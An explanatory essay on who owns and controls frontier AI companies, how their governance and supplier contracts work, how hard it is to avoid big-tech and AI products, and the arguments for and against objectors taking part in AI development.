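# Corporate ownership of AI and the argument that refusing to engage leaves its use unchallenged

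## The dispute over taking part, and who owns AI development

A small number of companies own most of what it takes to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI): the specialised chips, the data centres, the models and the applications most people use to access them. Many people object to what these companies do with AI, or to how fast they do it, but disagree about how to respond. Some say that objectors should take part anyway, because the companies will carry on regardless and staying out leaves decisions to people who care less. Others reply that taking part gives the companies labour, money, data or a better reputation, and achieves very little change in return.

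The dispute over taking part surfaced at Anthropic in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon publicly resigned after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his reasons and his colleagues' replies. Coxon thought that neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as careful. Two people who still worked there agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people.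 Samuel Marks, who runs another research team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. People who agree about the danger can evidently still disagree about taking part, and much of that disagreement is over what one person's presence or absence changes. That depends on who holds power over the companies.

### Terms

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and most lists add Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. AI safety is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over them.

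The economist Albert Hirschman supplied two further terms in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone who objects to an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or complain in order to change it, which he called voice. He started from the puzzle of why Nigeria's railways served their customers badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. The state covered the railways' losses, so exit did not hurt the people in charge. Exit also weakened voice, because the customers who switched to lorries were the ones who would have complained loudest.

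The argument against refusing to take part in AI comes from that example. Hirschman also saw that managers listen to a complaint more readily when the person complaining could leave. People can do both, as Coxon did when he left and complained in the same post. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies spoke up without leaving when they signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

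People use "refusal" for four ways of deliberately declining to take part: refusing to work for an AI company, to use its products, to supply it with data (writing, images, records of behaviour), or to advise or fund it. An engineer who turns down a job withholds skill, while a subscriber who cancels withholds a monthly fee and some evidence of demand. One person can refuse in one way and engage in another. A novelist may keep her books out of training data and still pay for a chatbot, and a researcher may decline an offer from Anthropic yet own a small stake in it through a pension fund.

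### Chips, data centres, models and products

AI development depends on chips. Nvidia designs most of the processors that companies use to train large models, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Nvidia's revenue for the three months to 26 July 2026 was $96.2 billion, roughly double the figure a year earlier, and $89 billion of it came from data centres, as Fortune reported that August in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. AMD sells similar chips, and Google and Amazon design their own, but TSMC also manufactures for most of these companies, so a buyer who switches designers often still depends on TSMC.

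Cloud companies rent out the data centres that hold the chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead this business, and much of the ordinary web also runs on their machines. Together with Meta, which builds mainly for itself, they planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after the first-quarter results. Frontier AI companies without a cloud business mostly rent their computing power. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

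Models belong to the companies that train them. In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of the large technology companies, listed the main players as Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. It said the list had hardly changed in two years, although in 2023 many challengers had seemed likely to emerge. All six companies are American, but several Chinese companies also train strong models. In November 2026 investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion.

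Users get AI products partly from the same companies and partly from the cloud companies. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in March 2026 and over 50 million paying subscribers, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, claimed six times the web visits and mobile sessions of the nearest rival AI application. Many other people never open a chatbot but get AI in software they already had. AI Now describes cloud companies moving business customers on to new AI features automatically and then raising the price. Even Anthropic sells through the companies it rents computing from. Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports. All three also sell AI models or services that compete with Anthropic's.

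### Owning, controlling and supplying

A list of shareholders is a poor guide to who runs a frontier AI company. Shares give their owners a claim on profits, but not always a vote. Whoever can choose and dismiss the directors controls the company, because the directors hire and fire the chief executive. A supplier with no votes can still have great influence if the company cannot operate without what the supplier sells.

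OpenAI and Anthropic have deliberately separated ownership from control. Both are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against a public purpose written into its charter. This legal form lets directors put something ahead of profit, but whether they do depends on who appoints them.

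### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit business in 2019, as OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* recounts. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation then held 26% of the new company, Microsoft held 27%, and other investors and employees held the rest, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Could Be The Biggest Ever*.

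Those percentages are more than a year old and have probably shrunk, because OpenAI has since sold many new shares. By April 2026 it had raised $122 billion in commitments, including $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, and an undisclosed amount from Microsoft. In November OpenAI took in the first $11 billion of another round, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, a year in which it made about $41 million in grants, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports.

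The foundation controls OpenAI Group through special voting rights, regardless of the size of that stake. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, these rights let it appoint every director and replace them at any time. Microsoft had a slightly larger holding at the restructuring but got no power to appoint directors. Accounts differ on whether the foundation alone can remove them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, described the foundation as having sole power to appoint and remove directors when she announced the terms. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by critics of the restructuring, says that only the foundation can appoint directors but that its right to dismiss them is "non-exclusive". If this is correct, somebody else could remove a director, but the foundation would still choose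 the successor.

Jennings also obtained two terms about safety. OpenAI Group's directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of even a model that falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

These are strong powers, but there is doubt about the people who hold them. Transformer notes that the foundation and the company had virtually identical boards at the restructuring, and that their members largely deferred to Sam Altman, the chief executive. The board that supervises the company therefore consists mostly of the company's own directors, and it includes Altman, whom they would have to dismiss.

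The nonprofit's directors did dismiss him once, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, he was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of such mission guardians who thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since the board members and leading researchers who cared most about safety have gone. That verdict is debatable, since some of those researchers might have left anyway. But the episode shows that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives directors little power if the company cannot function without the skilled staff who side with him.

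OpenAI's other essential supply is computing power, which it gets from companies that are also its shareholders. The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026) sets out the terms as of February 2026. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property and a share of its revenue, and its Azure cloud was the only one to host the basic service that other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models. Amazon's investment came with a contract for OpenAI to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years, on top of an existing $38 billion. OpenAI also planned to use five gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia's newest systems, the output of several large nuclear reactors. Some of the money suppliers invest in OpenAI therefore returns to them as payment for computing. Microsoft's hold seems to have loosened since then. By December 2026, OpenAI was planning to release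 a cybersecurity model on Amazon's cloud and on its own platform on the same day.

OpenAI has not listed its shares and, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026), does not plan to before 2027. But it has a strong reason to list. The Decoder relays a report that Amazon will provide $35 billion of its promised money only if OpenAI lists or achieves artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

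### Anthropic

Seven people who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest offering on record, which raised about $81 billion at $83 a share. A private sale to companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and TSMC raised another $26 billion. The shares closed the first day at $97.17, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports.

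Anthropic has five classes of share, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains what each one confers.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders' own holdings | One per share; 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders run | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
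| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None in ordinary matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Google owns 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's share would rise to 23.8% if it converted all its loans into stock, but an ownership cap that it chose not to waive prevents this for now. All of this is Class N stock. Amazon has no seat on the board and may not send an observer. The founders together own about 10% of the company, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports, but they outvote everyone else on general matters.

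The unusual part is the trust, which is designed to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and take none of its profits, as the company stressed when Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, joined them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the company created the special share in 2023 and let the trust's power over the board grow in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, presents it as an experiment in whether corporate governance could keep AI development safe. The trust now elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three.

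The trust has no direct power to remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It could still do so indirectly, if the trustees persuaded the four directors they elect or replaced them with four who were willing. On this point Anthropic's design looks sounder than OpenAI's, because the trustees are different people from the directors and have no money at stake.

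Other features have the opposite effect. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need a fully independent committee for nominating directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that it has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms. This is an old defence against hostile takeovers, but it also slows down anyone else who wants to change the board.

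In its prospectus, Anthropic justifies the seven founders' voting power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A critic would say that every founder believes this about themselves. The company also warned investors, in unusually plain terms, that its leaders may make decisions that permanently hurt the share price.

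### What a share listing changes

Listing Anthropic's shares has not given the public control of the company. Buyers of Class A shares can sell them but cannot win a vote against the founders, so in Hirschman's terms they have exit but almost no voice. Selling puts some pressure on the company, because a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the wealth of employees who hold stock. But nobody can tell from a sale whether the seller objected to Anthropic's safety practices or merely expected a bad quarter.

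Refusing to fund Anthropic has meanwhile become harder. The research firm Intropic estimates that index funds will buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of 2026, according to Khaleej Times. A saver with such a fund finances Anthropic without deciding to, and would have to change funds to stop.

The listing revealed figures that outsiders could previously only guess at, and they bear on how free Anthropic's directors are. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Payments of $69.8 billion on the company's commitments fall due within twelve months. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing brought in more, so it is in no danger of missing them. But its commitments total $895.4 billion, about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it can pay that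 only by growing very fast or raising money repeatedly. The clearest case is the Amazon contract, under which Anthropic owes Amazon's cloud at least $110 billion through April 2036 whether or not it uses the machines. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the agreement.

If the trust elected directors who wanted to halt the training of new models for a year, they would have the legal right to try, and no shareholder could vote them down. But the company would still have to pay these bills. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but they hardly need them, because their contracts to rent it computing power already push the company towards growth.

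### How research moved from universities to companies

University researchers once built AI systems comparable to those of companies. *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, traces how that ended. The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

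These data stop before the release of ChatGPT, but later counts show the same pattern. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical survey, found in its 2025 edition that companies had produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from about 60% in 2023. ("Notable" is a broader category than "largest", so the 60% does not mean that companies had lost ground after 2021.) Universities remained the main source of the most highly cited papers, but they can no longer afford to train frontier models.

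The shift has changed what a researcher gives up by refusing to work for a company. In 2005, a person who turned down an industrial laboratory could do much the same research at a university. Today that person can study companies' models, through whatever access the companies allow, or build much smaller ones. Both are worthwhile, and some of the best criticism of AI companies comes from people who study their models, but neither gives a researcher a part in deciding what a company trains next.

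### Whether scale favours the largest companies

AI Now attributes this concentration to the way the industry chose to make progress. Around 2012, researchers found that existing algorithms improved greatly with more data and computing power. The big technology companies owned more of both than anyone else and hired the people who knew how to use them. Their laboratories came to dominate the main research conferences, so their preference for scale shaped what the whole field regarded as progress. A challenger that accepts that bigger is better must rent computing power from the companies it hopes to challenge. The cloud companies are paid whichever model wins, and AI Now argues that data centre construction benefits them even if the AI boom fails.

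AI Now concludes that people who oppose the power of these companies must reject the industry's whole direction on large-scale AI. It considers the usefulness of any one product beside the point, because each product benefits the same few owners. This is an argument for broad refusal, by voters and governments as much as by individuals.

AI Now also claimed in the report that the industry had no profitable uses, or even any on the horizon. That was too strong, since Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, but the business is still unsettled, as the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The report's claim about concentration has held up much better since 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia now each own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

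Competition between AI companies is evidence against this. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and by autumn it appears to have overtaken OpenAI. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in November, unchanged in two months and below its own projections. The comparison is rough because the two companies may not count sales through cloud partners in the same way. Still, a five-year-old company would be unlikely to pass the market leader in a closed market. Prices have also fallen steeply. The 2025 AI Index put the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. The newest models cost far more, but users who are content with the older level of quality pay very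 little.

Competition protects customers from high prices, but it does much less for people who object to the speed or danger of AI development. According to Marks, companies keep building because they fear their competitors. A market with six fierce rivals may therefore be harder to slow down than one with a single owner, because a regulator could at least summon that owner.

Open-weight models offer an alternative to using the companies' products. Their makers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models without permission. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that is right, people who refuse a frontier AI company's products can use an open-weight model instead and lose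 little in quality. However, the estimate is an average across tests, and a model that matches another on tests can still do worse on long or unusual work. Most of the strong open-weight models also come from companies, which trained them on expensive chips and could stop publishing them at any time.

A company also owns Hugging Face, the website where developers publish and download most of these models. In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying that company for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported that month. Nvidia promised to leave the site open and has a good commercial reason to do so, since anyone who runs an open-weight model is likely to need chips, and Nvidia sells most of them. Even so, the purchase would make the main alternative to the frontier companies' products depend on the goodwill of the industry's main hardware supplier.

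## Whether ordinary technology can be used without the large firms

Anyone who wants to refuse these companies' products first has to find out where those products are used. In late 2018 the reporter Kashmir Hill tried to avoid Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Apple. She gave up one company a week for five weeks and all five in the sixth, and the technology site Gizmodo published her account early the next year. Her experiment predates ChatGPT, but most frontier AI companies now rent cloud computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a person trying to avoid AI today meets many of the same obstacles.

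### Six weeks without five companies

Hill could not have avoided the companies by willpower alone, because a phone contacts many companies that its owner never thinks about. The engineer Dhruv Mehrotra therefore built her a virtual private network, a server that handled all her devices' internet traffic. It blocked traffic to and from every address controlled by that week's company. Amazon controlled more than 23 million addresses, according to Gizmodo's *Week 1*. Mehrotra also counted how often her devices tried to connect to the blocked addresses. The counts for the first four companies below come from Gizmodo's *I Cut Microsoft Out of My Life*, and the last comes from Gizmodo's *I Cut Apple Out of My Life. It Was Devastating*.

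| Company | Attempted connections in a week | Some of what Hill lost |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nearly 300,000 | Netflix, Signal, Slack, her daughter's daycare apps |
| Facebook | About 15,000 | Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger |
| Google | Over 100,000 | Uber, Lyft, Spotify, Dropbox |
| Microsoft | Over 15,000 | LinkedIn, Skype, GitHub, her car's sound system |
| Apple | 11,000 | Her iPhone and laptop, iMessage, FaceTime |

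These are rough numbers from one household. Apps resend requests that fail, which probably inflates the Amazon figure. Many of the Apple attempts date from the first day, when Hill kept returning to her MacBook because she had no other working phone or computer. She also owned no Windows machine, so her Microsoft count is far lower than an office worker's would be.

The products Hill lost are more informative than the counts. When she gave up Facebook, she lost products that Facebook owns, but when she blocked Amazon or Google, she lost products of other companies, including some direct competitors.

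### Why other companies' services fail

Most of the failures in the Amazon week happened because many other companies run their sites and apps on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Netflix competes with Amazon for viewers but streams its films from AWS. Signal, the encrypted messaging app, also ran on AWS, even though AWS had threatened to drop it earlier that year. Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, told Hill that he had no good alternative.

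Some sites that ran on AWS kept working despite the block. Many companies also pay for a content delivery network, which keeps copies of a site on servers close to its visitors. Airbnb ran on AWS but delivered its pages through another company's network, so Mehrotra's blocker detected only that company's address and let the pages through. Gizmodo's own sites got through in the same way. The Amazon count therefore leaves out some of Hill's dependence on Amazon, and she concluded that a complete block was technically impossible.

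Google was hard to avoid because other companies build small Google components into their products. Gizmodo (2019) describes how Uber and Lyft could not accept a destination without Google Maps. Dropbox used a Google service to check that visitors were human, so it classed Hill as a machine and she could not sign in. She also could not open the system in which Gizmodo's staff write their articles, because she had always logged in with her Google account. Many other sites loaded very slowly because they were trying to load Google's fonts, advertisements and visitor statistics.

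Apple and Google make the two operating systems that nearly all smartphones run, and each controls the main app store on its system. Hill could not buy a smartphone that avoided both companies, so for the final week she used a $60 Nokia with number keys. A phone like that cannot run services that exist only as apps. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, gave her the example of workers who must fill in their timesheets on an iPhone or Android app to get paid.

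Gizmodo (2019) recounts that Hill, with all five companies blocked, struggled to send a 386-megabyte audio file to Alex Goldman of the podcast Reply All. The file was too large for her new email providers. Dropbox ran on AWS, and the file-sharing service from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran on Google's cloud. A friend had written a program for sending such files, but its website was also on AWS, and the other download site belonged to Microsoft. She finally downloaded the program from the friend's own server by typing commands that an expert dictated to her.

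### When a cloud fails for everyone

A large outage repeats Hill's experiment on many people at once. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault hit AWS's data centres in northern Virginia and took about fourteen and a half hours to clear, according to the times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Chan (2025), in *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services*, listed Snapchat, the games Roblox and Fortnite, and Signal among the services affected. Signal was still on AWS almost seven years after Hill lost access to it. DW also listed Hulu, Disney+, the language app Duolingo and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

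TechRadar (2025) also noted a jump in complaints about Lloyds, Halifax and the British tax authority on Downdetector, a site where users report faults. Complaints do not show how many customers lost access, and an outage of a few hours does not show whether a bank could leave Amazon if it had a year to prepare. But the obvious alternatives are Amazon's two main competitors, which also have outages. Exactly a year after the Amazon outage, a power failure at a Google data centre in London disrupted British banks, and customers of the banking app Revolut had trouble paying by card across Europe (Euronews, *Power outage hits Google Cloud services disrupting UK banks*, 2026).

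Hill had suspected that she constantly used Microsoft in ways her blocker could not detect, such as when a café's till ran Windows. The outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 supports her suspicion. It stopped Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services for more than twelve hours, and Downdetector received reports from 74 countries and territories, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). British police forces could not receive crime reports online, and pharmacists warned that prescriptions would be late because the health service's email was down, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud*. Patients waiting for medicine had not chosen Microsoft, and changing their own habits would not have helped them.

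### AI inside products people already had

AI has reached many people through the same products. Gmail has offered AI-written phrases since 2018, and Google Search now puts an AI summary above its links. *Not everyone wants to use AI* (Bekele, 2025) describes a study by the design scholars Nolwenn Maudet, Anaëlle Beignon and Thomas Thibault of how companies such as Google, Adobe and Snapchat present AI features. The companies gave AI the best positions on the screen and extra buttons, and made it easy to start by accident but hard to turn off.

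Those features are at least visible. If a bank uses an AI model to sort customer complaints, its servers send the text to the model, and nothing on the customer's phone shows it. A blocker like Mehrotra's would miss this. In *Why avoiding AI is not a viable solution*, Heilweil expects much of the industry's growth to come from such uses, because AI companies want to sell to businesses and governments. She argues that bosses, shops and platforms will decide for most people whether they use AI.

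Employers already make workers use AI, though not always by ordering them to. Noella Williams, a social media coordinator who objects to AI's environmental impact, told Bekele that her job required around fifteen posts a day. Her employer encouraged staff to use ChatGPT without quite requiring it, but she could not keep up without it. The chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, explicitly told teams in 2025 to show why AI could not do a task before they asked for more resources.

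Students can be in a similar position. Ella Gibson, a university librarian in Colorado, says professors encourage students to use AI in assignments, and the students then come to her with questions. She does not feel able to tell them to ignore their professor. She was speaking in *AI in Academic Libraries, Part Two* (Monnier, Noe and Gibson), a conversation among three librarians who dislike the technology to different degrees. Another of the three, Matthew Noe, says he has never knowingly used ChatGPT. Gibson doubts that anyone can fully opt out, since she sometimes fails to notice that a product contains AI.

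### What two products let a user switch off

In 2025, Google offered no setting to permanently remove AI summaries from its search results. A user could click a filter called "Web" after each search to see only links. Ruth Monnier, the third librarian, instead types "-ai" at the end of every query. Both methods are free, but users have to remember them each time. The minus sign also makes Google leave out pages containing the word that follows, so Monnier's method would hide relevant pages from someone looking for news about AI.

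Microsoft's office software is a more expensive case. Microsoft raised the price of home subscriptions to Microsoft 365 when it added its AI assistant, Copilot. Subscribers could turn Copilot off separately in Word, Excel and the other programs, but they still paid the higher price. To get the old price back, they had to switch to a "Classic" plan without Copilot. In Australia, where the personal plan had gone from A$109 to A$159 a year, the competition regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025. It alleged that the company had told about 2.7 million customers to accept the increase or cancel, and had shown them the Classic plan only once they began to cancel. By early November, Microsoft was offering Australian customers refunds. An entry in *Posts Tagged “Microsoft”* classifies the episode as a "dark pattern", the designers' term for an interface that tricks people into doing something they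 did not intend.

Australians who knew about the Classic plan could refuse Copilot and save A$50 a year. Subscribers who had not heard of it paid for a feature they may never have wanted. People with work accounts had no such choice, because the employer picks the plan.

### Whether critics who use the products are hypocrites

Critics of these companies often hear, "If you don't like the company, don't use its products." Hill ran her experiment to find out whether anyone could follow this advice, and concluded that Apple was the only one of the companies whose products people could avoid.

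People who make this reply usually imply that the critic is a hypocrite, someone who demands of others what she does not do herself or professes a belief she does not hold. A person who shops at Amazon and wants the government to regulate it is doing neither. She has asked for a law, and she can obey it when it comes. A person who tells her friends that it is wrong to pay for ChatGPT and quietly keeps her own subscription is a hypocrite, though she may still be right about ChatGPT.

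How fair the charge is also depends on how hard it would have been to abstain. One professor told Hill that he regularly blocks Google but had to turn the blocker off to pay his taxes, because the American tax authority's website used Google's visitor statistics. No one can reasonably be expected to avoid that kind of use, so it isn't evidence of the professor's opinion of Google. Hill admitted that some of her own use was different, because she liked watching television on demand too much to give up Amazon. If a critic calls Amazon's conduct intolerable and keeps watching Netflix, people may fairly question how intolerable she finds it.

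People and companies can use a product without endorsing its maker, but their use still helps the maker. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, was a prominent critic of Google but still paid Google for the maps on its website because it thought the alternatives were poor. Those payments helped Google even while Yelp was criticizing it.

### Whether users have consented

Companies can also treat use as evidence that people have agreed to AI, on the grounds that they would not use it if they did not want it. Unavoidable use weakens this argument for the same reason that it weakens the charge of hypocrisy. The professor's visit to the tax website shows neither that his criticism of Google is insincere nor that he accepts Google's tracking.

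Consent can be real even when refusing would be painful, as when a patient with toothache agrees to a dentist's treatment. But the dentist did not cause the toothache, and she explains what she is about to do. If the Australian regulator's account is correct, Microsoft created the pressure on its subscribers by raising the price and hiding the cheaper plan. Monnier describes a Zoom notice, with "Ok" as its only button, that an AI assistant is transcribing the video call. Clicking it shows little more than that the participant wanted to stay in the meeting.

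Critics go too far if they describe all use of AI as forced. Most of OpenAI's paying subscribers could presumably cancel at any time, so their payments are good evidence that they want ChatGPT, although not that they approve of how OpenAI trains its models or who controls it.

Withholding data is harder than withholding money, because other people can hand the data over. Gillmor points out that someone who uploads her address book to a service gives it her friends' details too. A person who refuses every AI product can still have her words recorded by a colleague's AI transcription tool. Noe proposes that colleagues ask everyone in a meeting before they turn the tool on, and accept the answer.

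### What remains possible, and for whom

During her week without Google, Hill replaced the products she had knowingly chosen, including her browser, search engine, calendar and email, in a few hours and at no cost. Her difficulties came from services that other companies had built on Google. Similarly, an AI user can cancel a chatbot subscription in minutes, or run an open-weight model if she has a good enough computer, but she cannot remove AI from her bank's or employer's software. After the experiment, Hill went back to all five companies, but she used them less and looked for alternatives where she could.

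Going further takes money and skill. The laptop that Hill used in the last two weeks sold for $1,399, and a larger account with a private email provider cost her €48 a year. She also had help that few people could get. A grant supported Mehrotra's work, and when Hill could not unlock the laptop, its maker sent its chief security officer to her house with another one. Hill's husband declined to take part, saying he had "a real job". Some disabled people may lose even more by refusing AI, since Noe acknowledges that some find it useful enough as an aid to outweigh its harms.

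Gillmor avoids the large firms about as thoroughly as anyone Hill met. He has no mobile phone, runs his own email and prefers to pay in cash. He told her that many people would like to do the same but cannot, for financial or practical reasons, and that he did not want to chastise them. Even he has an account on GitHub, a site owned by Microsoft where programmers share code.

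## The argument that refusal leaves AI unchallenged, premise by premise

Gillmor keeps some of his data from the large firms, but nothing suggests that they behave differently because of it. The usual complaint about refusal is that it burdens the person who refuses without affecting the company. That complaint rests on an argument that people seldom state in full.

1. Companies will build AI, and people will use it, whatever the objectors do.
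2. Those who take part can change how AI behaves or how people use it.
3. Those who refuse cannot gain comparable influence from outside.
4. The influence is worth what taking part costs.

Therefore objectors should take part.

The argument needs all four claims. If objectors could stop AI by staying out, staying out would be the most influential thing they could do. If taking part changed nothing, it would only help the companies, and if outsiders could get the same results, objectors could have the same influence without the drawbacks of taking part. Any influence they gained might also be too small to justify years spent making AI more powerful. The conclusion also rests on the assumption that taking part is permissible whenever it does more good than harm. People who worry about complicity, meaning responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others chiefly commit, reject that assumption.

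### The version for users

*To the Advocates of AI Shutdown* is the clearest version of the argument for people who use AI products. The essay is by Gesturing Towards Decolonial Futures, an arts and research collective co-founded by Andreotti, the dean of education at the University of Victoria in Canada. It addresses campaigners who want AI development halted. The collective describes their strategy as giving up AI publicly, shaming people who still use it, and expecting the example to spread until companies or governments give way.

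The collective objects that shame leads people to hide their chatbot use rather than stop, so nobody can discuss the risks with them or learn how marginalised people use AI. Many people certainly do hide their use. The Philosophical Salon cites a 2025 report by the security company UpGuard, in which over 80% of workers said they used AI tools that their employer had not authorised. But workers may hide their use because company rules forbid it. Senior executives were even more likely to use unauthorised tools, and fear of campaigners seems unlikely to explain their behaviour.

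The collective's other main objection is that consumers are the wrong target. It blames the worst harms on business and government uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, and on the companies that own the computing infrastructure. It argues that all this would continue if the public gave up chatbots, because none of it depends on everyday users.

This claim goes too far, because OpenAI's subscribers help to pay for models that the company also sells to businesses. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues the opposite in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Friends Don't Let Friends Prompt*. She told someone who used AI to make pictures for a role-playing game that every use strengthens the case for the next model and the next data centre. This persuaded the person after arguments about stolen art and energy had failed. One person's use makes a tiny difference to a company's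 plans, but the combined effect of millions of people is large.

If the collective is right about consumers, however, its point counts equally against the idea that an individual gains influence by using a chatbot, because someone who cannot affect a military contract by cancelling ChatGPT cannot do so by using it either.

The collective hopes to have influence in another way. Gesturing Towards Decolonial Futures' *Ecological Costs of AI* explains that the collective runs its own chatbots, such as Aiden Cinnamon Tea, to find out whether computing power can help people become wiser and more humble. The collective thinks that the worst uses of AI come from a culture of consumption and denial, and that changing that culture could eventually change politics and markets. That may be true, but people who publicly refuse AI are also trying to change the culture, and the collective itself says that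 principled refusals have exposed harms in the past. Its argument supports cultural and political action over private consumer choices, but doesn't settle whether that action should include using AI.

The collective thinks abstention does little to stop the worst harms, but it respects people who abstain and asks them to respect its own choice. It admits that it cannot prove its approach reduces harm, and adds that others cannot prove abstention will shift the distribution of power. This is a good reason for the two camps to tolerate each other, but a weak reason to change sides, because a person with serious objections to AI would need some evidence of benefit before setting them aside.

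The essay also suggests that refusal comes more easily to people in rich countries, where institutions listen to moral stands. Several members of the collective have lived in the Global South and say that refusal alone changed little there. Cria (2024), writing about AI and Aboriginal knowledge, nevertheless defends a flat "no" as an act of agency and a necessary part of the response. This is a good answer to the claim that refusal is only for the comfortable, but it gives no reason to think that a company will listen.

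### The version for safety researchers

Safety researchers who join AI companies have more reason than users to expect influence, because they work on the models themselves. Anthropic makes the argument for the company as a whole in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its model Claude should behave. The company considers AI potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls building it "a calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier.

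In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the argument to his own decision to leave a grant-making foundation and help write Claude's constitution. He thinks the technology Anthropic is building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for preventing this. In his view, the benefits of AI do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so the only justification left is that someone else would build it anyway.

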